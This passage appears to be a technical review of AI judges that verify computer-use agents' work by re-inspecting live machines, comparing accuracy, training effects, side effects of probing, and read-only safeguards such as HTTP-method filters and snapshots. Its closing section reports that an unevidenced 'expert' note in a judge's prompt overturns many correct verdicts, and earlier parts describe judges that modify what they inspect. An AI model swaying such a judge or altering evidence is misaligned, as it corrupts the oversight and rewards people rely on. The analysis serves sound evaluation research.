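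However, searching a recording can use many tokens. When Sun and colleagues ran their judge on recordings, it used 150,000 to 378,000 tokens per run, roughly four to ten times what it used on a live phone. With recordings, it looked at many images in repeated passes, whereas on the phone a database query could return the answer in a line of text. The tasks were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, if a judge has direct access to stored records, one query may use fewer tokens than a thorough search for the same fact in screenshots.

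Wan and colleagues save time as well as tokens. Condense and Ground need only the completed steps, so they can work while the actor is still running. In training runs on OSWorld tasks, this cut the time added to each round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. A re-checking judge could also prepare its summary of the recording while the actor runs, but it can't probe the terminal state until the actor has stopped.

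SeekJudge's scores worked well enough as a training reward to raise doubts about how often probing is necessary. Actors trained on them completed 3.3 percentage points more of the held-out tasks than actors trained on the benchmark's own scripts, averaged over two actors and three groups of OSWorld tasks. The gain was about five points for UI-TARS-1.5-7B but only 1.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each group had just 12 to 24 tasks for training and testing, and Wan and colleagues didn't include a re-checking judge in the comparison.

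A judge can't find a fact that the recording doesn't contain, however much it searches. For one test, Wan and colleagues chose 278 tasks because their screenshots left the outcome unclear to an earlier version of their judge. On these tasks, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 74.2, Codex 77.9 and a human expert 82.2. The expert's score suggests that even a careful person struggles with some of these recordings.

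## How much accuracy re-checking adds

Studies measure the gain from re-checking by comparing the accuracy of a judge that re-checks with that of another judge, so the gain looks larger when the other judge is weak. The measured gain also depends on which runs are tested and who decides whether each run succeeded. The four studies with the most useful numbers differ on all three points.

| Study | Runs | Reference labels | Judges without live access |
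|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 361 desktop runs and 116 phone runs for each of two actors | Scripts, plus human review of the desktop runs | Six trajectory judges on the same model |
| Sun and colleagues | 361 and 169 desktop runs, 74 phone runs | Scripts | A judge that sees only the last screenshot |
| Wang and colleagues | 414 desktop, 100 phone and 100 web runs | Scripts | Three trajectory judges on a small model |
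| Shi, Wang and colleagues | 516 runs on files, databases, office software and web search | Mostly scripts or people, with manual checks | The same model without tools |

Most of these runs took place on test desktops, emulated phones and self-hosted websites. The main exception is the search part of AJ-Bench, the benchmark by Shi, Wang and colleagues, where the judge opens pages on the public web.

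### Desktop runs with human labels

Cui and colleagues ran every judge on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the underlying model can't explain differences between the judges' results. The table shows how the judges performed against human labels on OSWorld-Verified. The weaker actor is UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the stronger one is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Judge | Weaker actor: precision | Recall | Agreement | Stronger actor: precision | Recall | Agreement |
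|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidGen (trajectory) | 73.6% | 60.4% | 82.0% | 92.6% | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| ZeroGUI (trajectory) | 76.6% | 79.4% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 83.7% |
| FullTrajEval (trajectory) | 74.8% | 76.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 89.5% | 84.7% |
| ProRe (re-checking) | 80.2% | 81.7% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 90.8% | 87.3% |
| VAGEN (re-checking) | 88.5% | 90.1% | 93.4% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 92.9% |

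On the weaker actor's runs, VAGEN's precision is about 12 points higher than the best trajectory judges'. The published rates suggest roughly 105 of these 361 runs succeeded. On that estimate, ZeroGUI marked about 25 failed runs as successes, ProRe about 21 and VAGEN about 12. A judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with the annotators on about 71% of the runs.

The results differ for the stronger actor's runs because one trajectory judge, AndroidGen, already had a precision of 92.6%. AndroidGen splits the task into sub-goals and passes a run only if the list of actions and the last screenshot show that the actor met all of them, so it misses nearly a quarter of the successes. VAGEN's precision is only slightly higher than AndroidGen's, but its recall is 18 points higher. Its precision and recall are each about six points higher than those of FullTrajEval, which reads the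 full list of actions and up to 15 screenshots. When evidence was missing, the trajectory judges had to be either strict or generous, while VAGEN could look for it. VAGEN gave about 26 wrong verdicts, against 55 for FullTrajEval.

VAGEN's lead over ZeroGUI comes mostly from its tools for inspecting the machine, since the lead nearly disappears without them.

The advantage of re-checking grows with longer runs. When Cui and colleagues gave the actor a larger step budget, FullTrajEval's accuracy fell significantly while VAGEN's stayed stable. A trajectory judge has more to search in a longer run, but the final state may be no harder to inspect.

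On AndroidWorld the differences were smaller. With Claude as the actor, VAGEN agreed with the scripts on 93.1% of runs, ProRe on 91.4% and FullTrajEval on 87.9%. VAGEN's lead over ProRe is two of the 116 verdicts.

### How the reference labels change the result

VAGEN's precision on the stronger actor's desktop runs is 79.2% when measured against the scripts, which count about 50 of the runs it passed as failures. The published rates imply that these include all or nearly all of the 34 runs that both annotators accepted. Counting those runs as successes leaves about 15 false positives and raises the precision to 94.0%.

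The scripts rejected the 34 runs for several reasons. In one task, the actor had to change Chrome's language to Korean. It used shell commands instead of the menus, and the script failed the run. Another task asked for a new column in a table that already had columns A and B. The actor put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. A user might reasonably object to the empty column between B and D, so the human label is also open to dispute.

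The annotators also reviewed every run that the scripts had passed and found no errors, so all the scripts' mistakes were successful runs marked as failures. These mistakes lowered the best judges' scores most, because a judge that correctly passes such a run loses measured precision. VAGEN's lead over ZeroGUI on the stronger actor's runs was 5.9 points when scored against the scripts and 9.2 against the human labels.

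Both annotators were researchers in the field. They disagreed on only four of the 38 runs that at least one of them wanted to overturn, and in those cases the script's verdict stood. The description of the procedure does not mention blinding. An annotator who knew a judge's verdict might have been more willing to accept its interpretation of an ambiguous task.

Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in OSWorld's scripts. Their judge had 28 false positives on OSWorld, and they attribute about 18 of these to script errors. Counting those 18 runs as successes would lower the judge's false-positive rate (the share of failed runs it passes) from 13.9% to about 5.5%. They don't correct the rival judges' rates this way, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the one measured with the scripts.

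A model from a different family reviewed 81 recorded runs on which the judge disagreed with the reference label, without being shown either verdict. Its verdict matched the judge's on 51 runs and the label on 20, and was inconclusive on the other ten. A second model reached a verdict on 51 of the 81 runs and agreed with the judge on 34 of those. These results support the suspicion that many labels are wrong, but the reviewing models were given only the log and a few screenshots, so they could have missed state that neither showed.

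### False positives when success is rare

Sun and colleagues compared their judge with a model that sees only the last screenshot and with a script that a model writes for each task. The counts below follow from their published rates, with an abstention counted as a failure.

| Environment | Judge | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (201 failed, 160 succeeded) | Last screenshot | 56 | 120 | 73.4% |
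| OSWorld | Generated script | 52 | 125 | 75.9% |
| OSWorld | Re-checking | 28 | 114 | 79.5% |
| ScienceBoard (129 failed, 40 succeeded) | Last screenshot | 32 | 24 | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 28 | 29 | 76.9% |
| ScienceBoard | Re-checking | 7 | 24 | 86.4% |
| AndroidWorld (41 failed, 33 succeeded) | Last screenshot | 6 | 23 | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 8 | 28 | 82.4% |
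| AndroidWorld | Re-checking | 3 | 29 | 90.5% |

On OSWorld, re-checking halves the false-positive rate, from 27.9% to 13.9%, but slightly lowers recall, from 75.0% to 71.3%. The re-checking judge decides 78% of runs and agrees with the scripts on 88.7% of those. On ScienceBoard, a judge that always answered "failure" would reach 76.3% agreement. The last-screenshot judge scores lower than that, the generated scripts score about the same, and only the re-checking judge scores clearly higher.

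A judge that sees one screenshot is a weak baseline, and better use of a recording can matter as much as live access. Sun and colleagues tested two judges on 1,019 recorded runs with human labels. Both judges make a single call to Gemini 3 Flash, but they differ in their prompts and in how much of the recording they read. One agreed with the labels on 82.2% of the runs and the other on 87.0%, a gap nearly as large as some of the gains from re-checking.

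A stronger model did not make up for missing evidence on the phone runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Gemini 3 Flash, the last-screenshot judge got only one more of the 74 verdicts right, and the re-checking judge was still about 12 points more accurate.

The value of a lower false-positive rate depends on how often the actor succeeds. If s is the share of runs that succeed, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, then:

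precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

The next table applies this to the two OSWorld judges, assuming r and f don't change with the actor's success rate. The counts are for 1,000 runs.

| Share of runs that succeed | Last screenshot: correct and wrong passes | Precision | Re-checking: correct and wrong passes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.3% (as measured) | 332 and 155 | 68% | 316 and 77 | 80% |
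| 20% | 150 and 223 | 40% | 143 and 111 | 56% |
| 5% | 38 and 265 | 12% | 36 and 132 | 21% |

When only 5% of runs succeed, even the re-checking judge rewards nearly four failed runs for each successful one, a precision of about 20%. Correcting the 18 script errors would raise precision to about 40%, so these errors affect the result more than the choice between the two judges does.

False positives are especially harmful when training compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose an actor fails a task eight times. A perfect judge would give all eight attempts the same reward, so the actor would learn nothing from the comparison. If errors were independent, the last-screenshot judge would pass at least one attempt in 93% of such cases and the re-checking judge in 70%. Training would then reinforce the behavior in a failed attempt. A judge probably repeats its mistakes on the same task,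 which would concentrate the errors in fewer tasks without removing them.

If 5% of runs succeed, a judge with 75% recall needs a false-positive rate below about 4% for at least half of the runs it rewards to be real successes. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, the trajectory judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, reportedly has very few false positives. If it kept a similar rate and good recall on desktop runs like these, live inspection would add much less. None of the four studies compares it with a re-checking judge. A low false-positive rate on other runs can't replace that comparison, because a judge can achieve a low rate by passing very few runs, and some test sets contain few runs whose outcome depends on hidden state.

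### AJ-Bench

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of tools directly with AJ-Bench, in which a model judges the same material with and without access to the environment. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replay the actor's steps to restore the environment to its final state. For the search tasks, the judge can browse the web.

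The scores below are F1, as percentages. The last column shows what a judge would score by always answering "success". The paper does not report these values, which are calculated from the published error rates.

| Task group | Runs | GPT-5 mini: without and with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2: without and with tools | Always "success" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 60.8 and 65.9 | 63.7 and 72.5 | 64 |
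| Deep search | 156 | 68.4 and 75.7 | 62.9 and 82.1 | 80 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 and 67.5 | 60.3 and 72.6 | 62 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 and 67.3 | 66.3 and 72.7 | 64 |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 45.1 and 76.3 | 58.4 and 83.1 | 67 |
| Word | 24 | 48.4 and 72.2 | 69.8 and 78.6 | 67 |
| Excel | 38 | 64.4 and 81.9 | 70.1 and 79.7 | 67 |
| Average | 516 | 59.0 and 72.4 | 64.5 and 77.3 | 67 |

Tools raised the average F1 score by about 0.13 for both models. The paper's headline figure, a gain of 0.13 to 0.72, is for GPT-5 mini. Without tools, both models scored below a judge that passes every run. F1 does not count correctly failed runs, so it favours lenient judges, and some of the improvement comes from the models becoming less strict.

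With tools for re-checking, GPT-5 mini's recall on PowerPoint tasks rose from 33% to 71%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 14% to 16%. DeepSeek's recall on deep search rose from 51% to 83%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 21% to 36%. On Excel tasks, GPT-5 mini's false-positive rate fell from 37% to 9%, and its recall improved as well. Anyone choosing a judge for training needs these separate rates, because F1 scores alone don't show which kind of error the tools removed.

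The average also weights each group equally, so 24 Word runs count as much as 156 deep-search runs. Weighted by number of runs, the average gain is 9.5 points for GPT-5 mini and 13.7 for DeepSeek.

Choosing a better model can help as much as adding tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools and about two points lower than DeepSeek with tools. On these averages, only DeepSeek with tools beats the best models without them, although Shi, Wang and colleagues claim that their tool-using judges do so consistently.

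Tools helped in 11 of 12 comparisons covering four more models on three of the task groups. The exception was on file tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools. The software that runs the judge also affects accuracy. In a version rebuilt in ReAct, a format that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 on wide search, nearly ten points lower than without tools.

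Their other experiments varied the judge's effort and its view of the screen:

- More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored about the same with and without its reasoning mode.
- More turns with the tools improved DeepSeek's scores in every group tested, with most of the gain in the first few turns. Word and PowerPoint tasks needed the most.
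- Seeing both a screenshot and a structured list of screen elements was best for Excel, but for Word the screenshot alone did better.

The paper's confidence intervals reflect only the variation between three repeated runs of each judge. For deep search, GPT-5 mini's intervals are 66.2 to 70.7 without tools and 74.9 to 76.5 with them, so variation between runs alone doesn't explain the gain. For Word, DeepSeek's intervals with and without tools overlap almost completely. Choosing a different 12 Word tasks could change the score further, and the intervals don't measure that.

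AJ-Bench's reference labels for wide search are majority votes among six language models, so a judge may get credit for sharing their mistakes. The benchmark also leaves out shopping and travel, so the gains it measures on the public web come from relatively stable pages. A judge checking live prices or bookings may do worse.

### Smaller models and web tasks

Re-checking can also lower accuracy if the model is poor at operating the interface. Wang and colleagues tested several designs on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters, and also ran their own design on GPT-5.4. The table shows agreement with the scripts.

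| Judge | Model | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL (trajectory) | 4B | 63.71% | 68.25% | 57.75% |
| ZeroGUI (trajectory) | 4B | 71.50% | 73.00% | 51.00% |
| VAGEN (re-checking) | 4B | 65.34% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| Wang and colleagues' design, prompted | 4B | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% |
| Wang and colleagues' design, prompted | GPT-5.4 | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% |
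| Wang and colleagues' design, trained | 4B | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% |

VAGEN led ZeroGUI by about six points on OSWorld-Verified when both used Claude, but trailed it by about six points on OSWorld when both used the 4-billion-parameter model. ZeroGUI had some advantage in the second comparison because its score came from a majority vote over four runs, while the other scores were averages over four runs. But VAGEN also scored only slightly higher than DigiRL, which sees one screenshot. A larger model does not guarantee higher accuracy either, since GPT-5.4 with live access did worse than DigiRL with the small model on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks.

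The most direct evidence about live re-checking on interactive websites comes from WebArena-Verified Hard, and it is weak. Each judge ruled four times on each of 100 runs on self-hosted sites. The trained judge, whose training used only desktop tasks, was right in 251 of 400 verdicts. Its untrained version was right in 246, GPT-5.4 in 234 and the best trajectory judges in 231.

Wang and colleagues say that the set of 100 runs includes successes and failures, but they don't report how many of each. The best result in the table, 62.75%, would be worse than always answering "failure" if 37 or fewer runs had succeeded, or always answering "success" if 63 or more had. The set was chosen for its difficulty, so it may well contain few successes.

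Chance could also explain the ranking. If the four verdicts on each run were independent, the 95% margin of error around 62.75% would be about five points either way. If the judge always repeated its verdict on a run, there would be only 100 independent results, and the margin would be more than nine points. The actual margin is probably between these. The five-point lead over the best trajectory judge is within the margin for a difference between two such scores, unless the judges tend to err on the same runs. Testing that would require comparing their verdicts run by run.

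Sun and colleagues' larger web test doesn't show whether reopening a site makes a judge more accurate, because their judge worked only from recordings. It agreed with the scripts on 82.7% of 715 WebArena runs, compared with 81.3% for the best rival, CUAJudge. This difference of about ten verdicts reflects how the judge searches a recording.

### Effects on the actor

A judge can improve an actor's results without any training by choosing among several attempts. Cui and colleagues derive the expected success rate when an actor tries a task N times and a judge selects one attempt at random from those it passes. If it passes none, the choice is random among all N. With p for the actor's success rate and a for the judge's accuracy, which they assume is the same for successes and failures, the result is:

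P(N) = (pa / α)(1 − βᴺ) + p(1 − a)βᴺ⁻¹

Here α = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) is the chance that the judge passes an attempt, and β = 1 − α is the chance that it rejects one. As N grows, the actor's success rate approaches the judge's precision, pa/α, and more attempts cannot raise it beyond that.

For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 0.224. The formula then limits the success rate to 62% with VAGEN, which agrees with the scripts 85.0% of the time, and to 52% with ZeroGUI, which agrees 78.9% of the time. With five attempts, the rates would be 53% and 46%. These numbers are too optimistic because the formula treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, while a real actor fails some tasks every time. In the actual experiment, the actor did as well in five attempts with VAGEN as in eight attempts with the other judges.

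Cui and colleagues then trained the same actor on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% when VAGEN supplied the rewards and to 30.5% with ProRe. Every judge improved the actor, including those that saw only the last screenshot. ZeroGUI and FullTrajEval improved it more than the judges that received less of the recording. The gains were generally larger with more accurate judges.

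VAGEN led ProRe by about 14 of 361 tasks. The paper gives one result for each judge, so the difference could partly reflect chance in training. Cui and colleagues also didn't train an actor on verdicts from a version of VAGEN without access to the machine, so the experiment shows that VAGEN's rewards worked well, but not how much re-checking contributed.

Wang and colleagues report smaller gains in Pass@4, the share of tasks the actor completes at least once in four attempts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter actor on 206 OSWorld tasks and tested it on those and on 74 harder tasks that involve several applications.

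| Source of rewards | Tasks completed at least once, out of 280 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 123 | 43.93% |
| ZeroGUI | 127 | 45.36% |
| Their judge, prompted | 128 | 45.71% |
| Their judge, trained | 132 | 47.14% |

The actor completed nine more tasks after training with the trained judge's rewards, including four of the 74 it had not trained on. The trained judge's lead over ZeroGUI is five tasks. Differences this small could easily change in a second training run.

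Probing can explain only part of this gain, because the trained judge probed in just 4.28% of its verdicts. Each training batch contained eight attempts at each of eight tasks, so on average fewer than three of the 64 attempts led to a probe. A single corrected verdict can still matter, because it changes how the other seven attempts at the same task compare. If probes were spread randomly, about 30% of the groups of eight would contain at least one. Probes probably cluster on tasks with hidden state, which would make the real share lower.

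The prompted judge's results are also evidence against a large role for probing. It probed more often, in 5.70% of cases, but its actor completed fewer tasks. The judges differed more obviously in how often they missed a success. During this training, the trained judge had a false-negative rate of 4.6%, compared with 10.0% for the prompted one. It also agreed with the scripts more often overall, in 81.4% of cases compared with 77.8%. Better reading of the recordings could explain much of that improvement.

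According to the scripts, 18.6% of the trained judge's verdicts were wrong. It missed few successes, so it must have passed failed runs in at least 13% of all cases. It probed too rarely to have inspected more than about a third of these runs, so at least 9% of all runs received a false reward based on the recording alone. Some of these may be correct runs that the scripts rejected. To measure how much probing itself contributes, researchers would have to train a second actor on the same judge's verdicts with probing disabled.

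## Changes the judge makes to what it inspects

A judge that opens pages and runs commands can change the account or machine it is judging. Some changes harm the user, such as accidentally cancelling an order, and others corrupt the evidence. Suppose a user asks an actor to mark a message from a bookshop as read, and the actor does nothing. If the judge opens the message, the mail service marks it as read, and the inbox then seems to confirm that the actor did the work. The judge could have avoided this by looking at the inbox before opening anything.

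### Documented changes and likely ones

In Shi, Wu and colleagues' desktop runs, the scripts counted 19 fewer successes after the Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 than after judges that only viewed screenshots, a difference of about 6% of the set. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the judge's changes, but it misses any change that didn't affect the script's verdict, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

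The published examples are mostly harmless. In the Do Not Disturb case, Cui and colleagues' judge opened the wrong menu but then closed it with the Escape key. The clipboard check, which Sun and colleagues leave until last, disturbs only the screen. Shi, Wu and colleagues' judge tried to restart a media player, and would have changed more if its clicks had closed the player.

All of this happened on test machines. Neither these three groups nor Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge changes something on a live site. The hazards below are inferred from how websites commonly work, not from recorded incidents.

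| What the judge does | What may change | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an unread message | The service marks it as read | The user overlooks the message |
| Opens a product page | The account's browsing history gains an entry | The history no longer shows which products the actor viewed |
| Follows a link that works only once | The link expires | The user can't use it |
| Logs in from a new browser | The service ends the user's other session | The user loses unsaved work |
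| Clicks the button beside the intended one | The shop cancels the order or places it again | The user loses the order or pays twice |

### Instructions and enforced limits

The easiest protection against such changes is an instruction in the judge's prompt. Wang and colleagues tell their web Probe, the model that operates the interface, never to create, edit, delete, send, submit or purchase anything. It must also stay on the self-hosted test sites and not follow links to public ones such as Google. The desktop Probe is told not to save, delete or edit, and the phone Probe must not modify user data.

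These rules work only if the model follows them. The desktop Probe can click, type and press keys, and its prompt includes the computer's password for commands that need administrator rights. Wang and colleagues describe no software that would stop a forbidden click. A model can break a rule by mistake, for example by pressing Enter in a dialog where "Delete" is the selected button.

Rare mistakes add up in training. If a judge made one forbidden change in every 10,000 steps, it would make about 140 in one pass of Cui and colleagues' training, which involves an estimated 1.4 million judge steps.

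Cui and colleagues use a strict read-only prompt for their judge, VAGEN, and a second language model to check its operations, but only in an experiment where VAGEN judges the same run several times. Otherwise, the prompt only tells VAGEN to prefer low-risk probes. When judging the desktop runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN made 920 calls to its shell tool and 178 to its Python tool, both of which can read from and write to the disk.

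Sun and colleagues enforce the limit in software. Their judge can only choose from a fixed list of read-only commands. The software also inspects the details the judge supplies with each command and rejects any that hide another command. For example, if the judge supplied the filename "notes.txt; rm notes.txt" and the software pasted it into a command line, the machine would read the file and then delete it.

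It then tests whether anything changed anyway by computing a *digest* of the stored files and records that the checks inspect, once before the checks run and once after. A digest is a short code calculated from the data, and even a small change almost always gives a different code. If the codes match, the files and records are almost certainly unchanged. The comparison doesn't cover other data or unsaved work on the screen, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the judge or a background process made the change.

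The fixed list also restricts what the judge can find, because it allows screenshots but not scrolling or opening menus. This matters little on a phone whose databases the judge can read. On a live shopping site, however, the judge needs to click through to the order page, and the same rule would limit it to the page the actor left open.

Sun and colleagues gave unrestricted access to the phone to the competing test scripts, which a model writes for each task. They ran these scripts last on each terminal state so that any changes the scripts made could not affect the other judges.

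### Allowing only requests that read

On a website, a network filter could replace the list of commands. Each HTTP request a browser sends has a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), defines a method as *safe* if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe, while POST, PUT and DELETE are not.

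A filter that passes only safe HTTP methods would let the judge open the order page, but would normally block the request if the judge then clicked the cancel button by mistake. Unlike a prompt, the filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But the method doesn't always show what a request does, as these invented examples illustrate.

| Request | What it does | Filter's decision | Result |
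|---|---|---|---|
| GET the page for order 1107 | Shows the order | Pass | The judge sees the order |
| POST a cancellation of order 1107 | Cancels the order | Block | The order survives a mistaken click |
| GET a link that cancels order 1107 | Cancels the order | Pass | The user loses the order |
| POST a search of the order history | Finds matching orders | Block | The page may show no orders |

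The third row is possible because the standard defines what the client asks for, but the server may do more. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, notes that a server can write logs or keep statistics when it receives a safe request. It can also mark a message as read or use up a single-use link. A badly designed site may cancel an order when someone follows an ordinary link.

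The fourth row reflects a common workaround, in which developers send a complex search by POST instead of GET. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, a GET request has to carry its search filters in the address, where they run into length limits and end up in access logs. POST avoids this, but any software between the browser and the server must then treat the search as a request that changes something.

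Blocking a search can also produce a wrong verdict. If the order history appears empty because the search was blocked, the judge may conclude that the actor never placed the order. The filter should therefore report each blocked request to the judge, so that the judge can treat the check as inconclusive.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) specifies a type of request that could narrow this gap. It carries its search terms in the body, as POST does, but is explicitly safe. A 2025 IETF draft of the same standard lists POST as only "potentially" unsafe, and QUERY removes that ambiguity. A filter could pass every QUERY request, but this helps only on sites that adopt the method. On other sites, somebody would have to list the harmless POST addresses by hand, which brings back some of the work of writing a script for each task.

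Encryption also complicates the filter. *WAREX* (2025), a framework that tests how web agents cope with faults, places a proxy between the browser and the site. The proxy keeps a separate encrypted connection to each side, so it can decrypt a request, process it and encrypt it again. A filter in this position could read each request's HTTP method, but it would also handle the user's passwords and payment details. A filter inside the browser avoids the extra decryption. Either filter would usually have to let the judge log in first, because most login forms use POST.

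### Snapshots and replays

A snapshot makes changes temporary but doesn't prevent them. Sun and colleagues start each pass of their judge from the same snapshot of the phone, so if one pass disturbs the screen, the next is unaffected. They take the snapshot after the benchmark's own script has run, so it would include any change the script made, and every pass would start with that change.

The snapshot also covers only the phone. If a shopping app stores its orders on a company's server, restoring the phone won't bring back an order that the judge cancelled.

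Wang and colleagues' fresh replay for every trial also keeps one judge's probes from affecting another's evidence, provided that the same actions produce the same result. Their requirement of six matching replays removes many unstable runs but not all of them. If a run succeeds with probability q on each replay, and the replays are independent, the chance that all six agree is:

q⁶ + (1 − q)⁶

| Chance of success on each replay | Chance that all six outcomes agree |
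|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

A run that fails one time in ten therefore has about an even chance of passing this test. Comparing final screenshots should exclude more of these runs. If one still passes and then fails on the replay that the judge inspects, a label from the earlier replays would be wrong for the state that replay produced.

In training, they avoid this problem by running the benchmark's script on each final state and recording its verdict before the Probe acts. The judge then can't change its own reference label, so if the Probe damages a correct result and the judge reports a failure, the judge's verdict counts as wrong. Shi, Wu and colleagues ran their scripts after the judge, so in the same situation the judge's verdict could count as right.

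Within a single attempt, however, the Probe's earlier actions can still mislead it. Wang and colleagues' judge can call the Probe twice, and the second call starts from the state the first one left, with no record of what the Probe did. If the Probe closed a window and lost an unsaved edit during the first call, it might conclude during the second that the actor never made the edit. ProRe guards against this by discarding claims about changes its own probing agent made.

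### Several judgments on one machine

Judging a run several times and taking a majority vote can cancel out random errors. Cui and colleagues wanted to do this without the overhead of snapshots or the unreliability of replays. They noticed that judging is mostly reading, so they restricted VAGEN to read-only operations and ran several judgments in sequence on one machine, without resetting it.

The possible gain is large. If a judge's accuracy is a and its errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right with probability:

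a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

VAGEN agrees with human labels on 92.9% of Claude's desktop runs. If its errors were independent, a majority vote of three verdicts would raise that to 98.6%. The real gain will be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same run.

Cui and colleagues report that repeated judging improved VAGEN's accuracy more than that of the other methods they compared. Repeated judging also improved VAGEN's accuracy without the read-only restriction, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with it. They conclude that judging rarely requires changing key evidence.

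This is reasonable evidence that VAGEN seldom damaged the information it needed on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about other side effects, because a judge can delete an unrelated file and still give the right verdict. Cui and colleagues warn of accidental deletions and changed settings, and recommend running such judges in isolated environments with limited permissions.

Sharing a machine also weakens the majority vote. Suppose each judgment has a chance c of destroying the deciding evidence just after reading it. Every later judgment then sees the damaged state. With N judgments, where N is odd, most of them see damaged evidence if the damage occurs in the first (N − 1)/2. The chance of this is:

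1 − (1 − c)^((N − 1)/2)

If c is 2%, the chance is 2% with three judgments, 4% with five and about 8% with nine. More votes cancel more random errors, but they also give the judge more opportunities to alter the evidence for later votes. Running each judgment on a separate copy of the state removes this risk. Nobody has published a value of c for VAGEN, though the small effect of the restriction suggests that it was low on these desktop tasks.

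### Precautions on live sites

A judge checking a live shop has no copy of the site to work on, so replaying a purchase would buy the item again. The account may also belong to a real person, and a mistake by the judge can cost them money or expose their private messages.

A site may limit inspection. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that lets agents call a site's internal interfaces without loading its pages. Of the 94 live domains tested, 24 used basic rate limits (caps on how many requests a visitor can make), another nine used a firewall such as Cloudflare's, and 61 had no significant bot detection. The paper warns that its selection may favour permissive sites.

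*TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents on different versions of sites, lists CAPTCHAs and uncontrolled changes to content among the reasons not to test on the live web. A site's terms of use may forbid all automated access. If a judge makes too many requests, it may get an error page instead of the order, and the site may lock the user's account.

*ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks on live sites, stops the actor just before it completes the task. A person first does the task while an annotator identifies the final request and its address, method and required fields. When the actor sends a matching request, the benchmark's software records the contents and blocks the request before it reaches the site. All other traffic goes through, so the actor still works with the real pages.

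For the purchase of *Middlemarch*, the captured request could show the title, quantity and delivery address, but not whether the shop would have accepted the payment. There would also be no order for a re-checking judge to look up. A full basket or a newly saved address might remain in the account, because the actor sent those requests before the blocked one. The block also depends on the annotation, so the purchase could go through if the actor found another route to checkout that used a different request.

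*ClawBench* leaves out tasks whose effects can't be contained by blocking a single request, such as uncontrolled changes to account settings, tasks with several irreversible steps, and payments or subscriptions without a safe point to intercept. The outcome of many such tasks is in the account rather than on the last screen, so the benchmark excludes some of the cases where re-checking the account would help most.

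The same technique could protect an account while the judge inspects it, by listing the requests that cancel or repeat an order and blocking them. Unlike a filter based on HTTP methods, this would let harmless POST searches through, but it would miss any dangerous request that nobody had listed.

*SusBench* (2025), which tests whether agents fall for manipulative website designs, gives each task a one-time browser session that leaves no history. A judge could use such a session to check a public page without adding to the user's browsing history. It would have to log in to check an order history, and any change it made to the account would remain after the session ended. It would also be unable to see anything the agent had left open in its own session, such as an unsaved form.

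Liu and colleagues exclude tasks that need a login. That protects users, but it leaves orders, bookings and sent messages untested.

Developers can open a separate test account, which keeps the judge away from the user's messages and saved cards and lets them record the account's state before the run. Orders from a test account are still real, so someone has to pay for them or cancel them. A new account may also lack the past orders, saved addresses and member prices that complicate the task for a real customer, so success there doesn't show that the agent would handle the customer's own account correctly.

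## How a re-checking judge reaches a wrong verdict

Live access gives a judge more evidence, but a single remark in its prompt can change how it weighs that evidence.

### A note that contradicts the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour a conclusion suggested in advance. The judges had the actor's full recording, tools for inspecting the finished work, and instructions to investigate before ruling. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt which said that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident that the actor had left some requirements unmet or, in the reverse version, had met them all. This sentence offered no evidence and always contradicted the verdict the judge gave without it.

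Four models judged about 980 runs each. The runs came from AJ-Bench's file, database and search tasks, from SWE-Bench Verified, and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. None involved a purchase or a graphical interface. Each model judged each run three times with the note and three times without it, and the majority verdict counted.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict every verdict |
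|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

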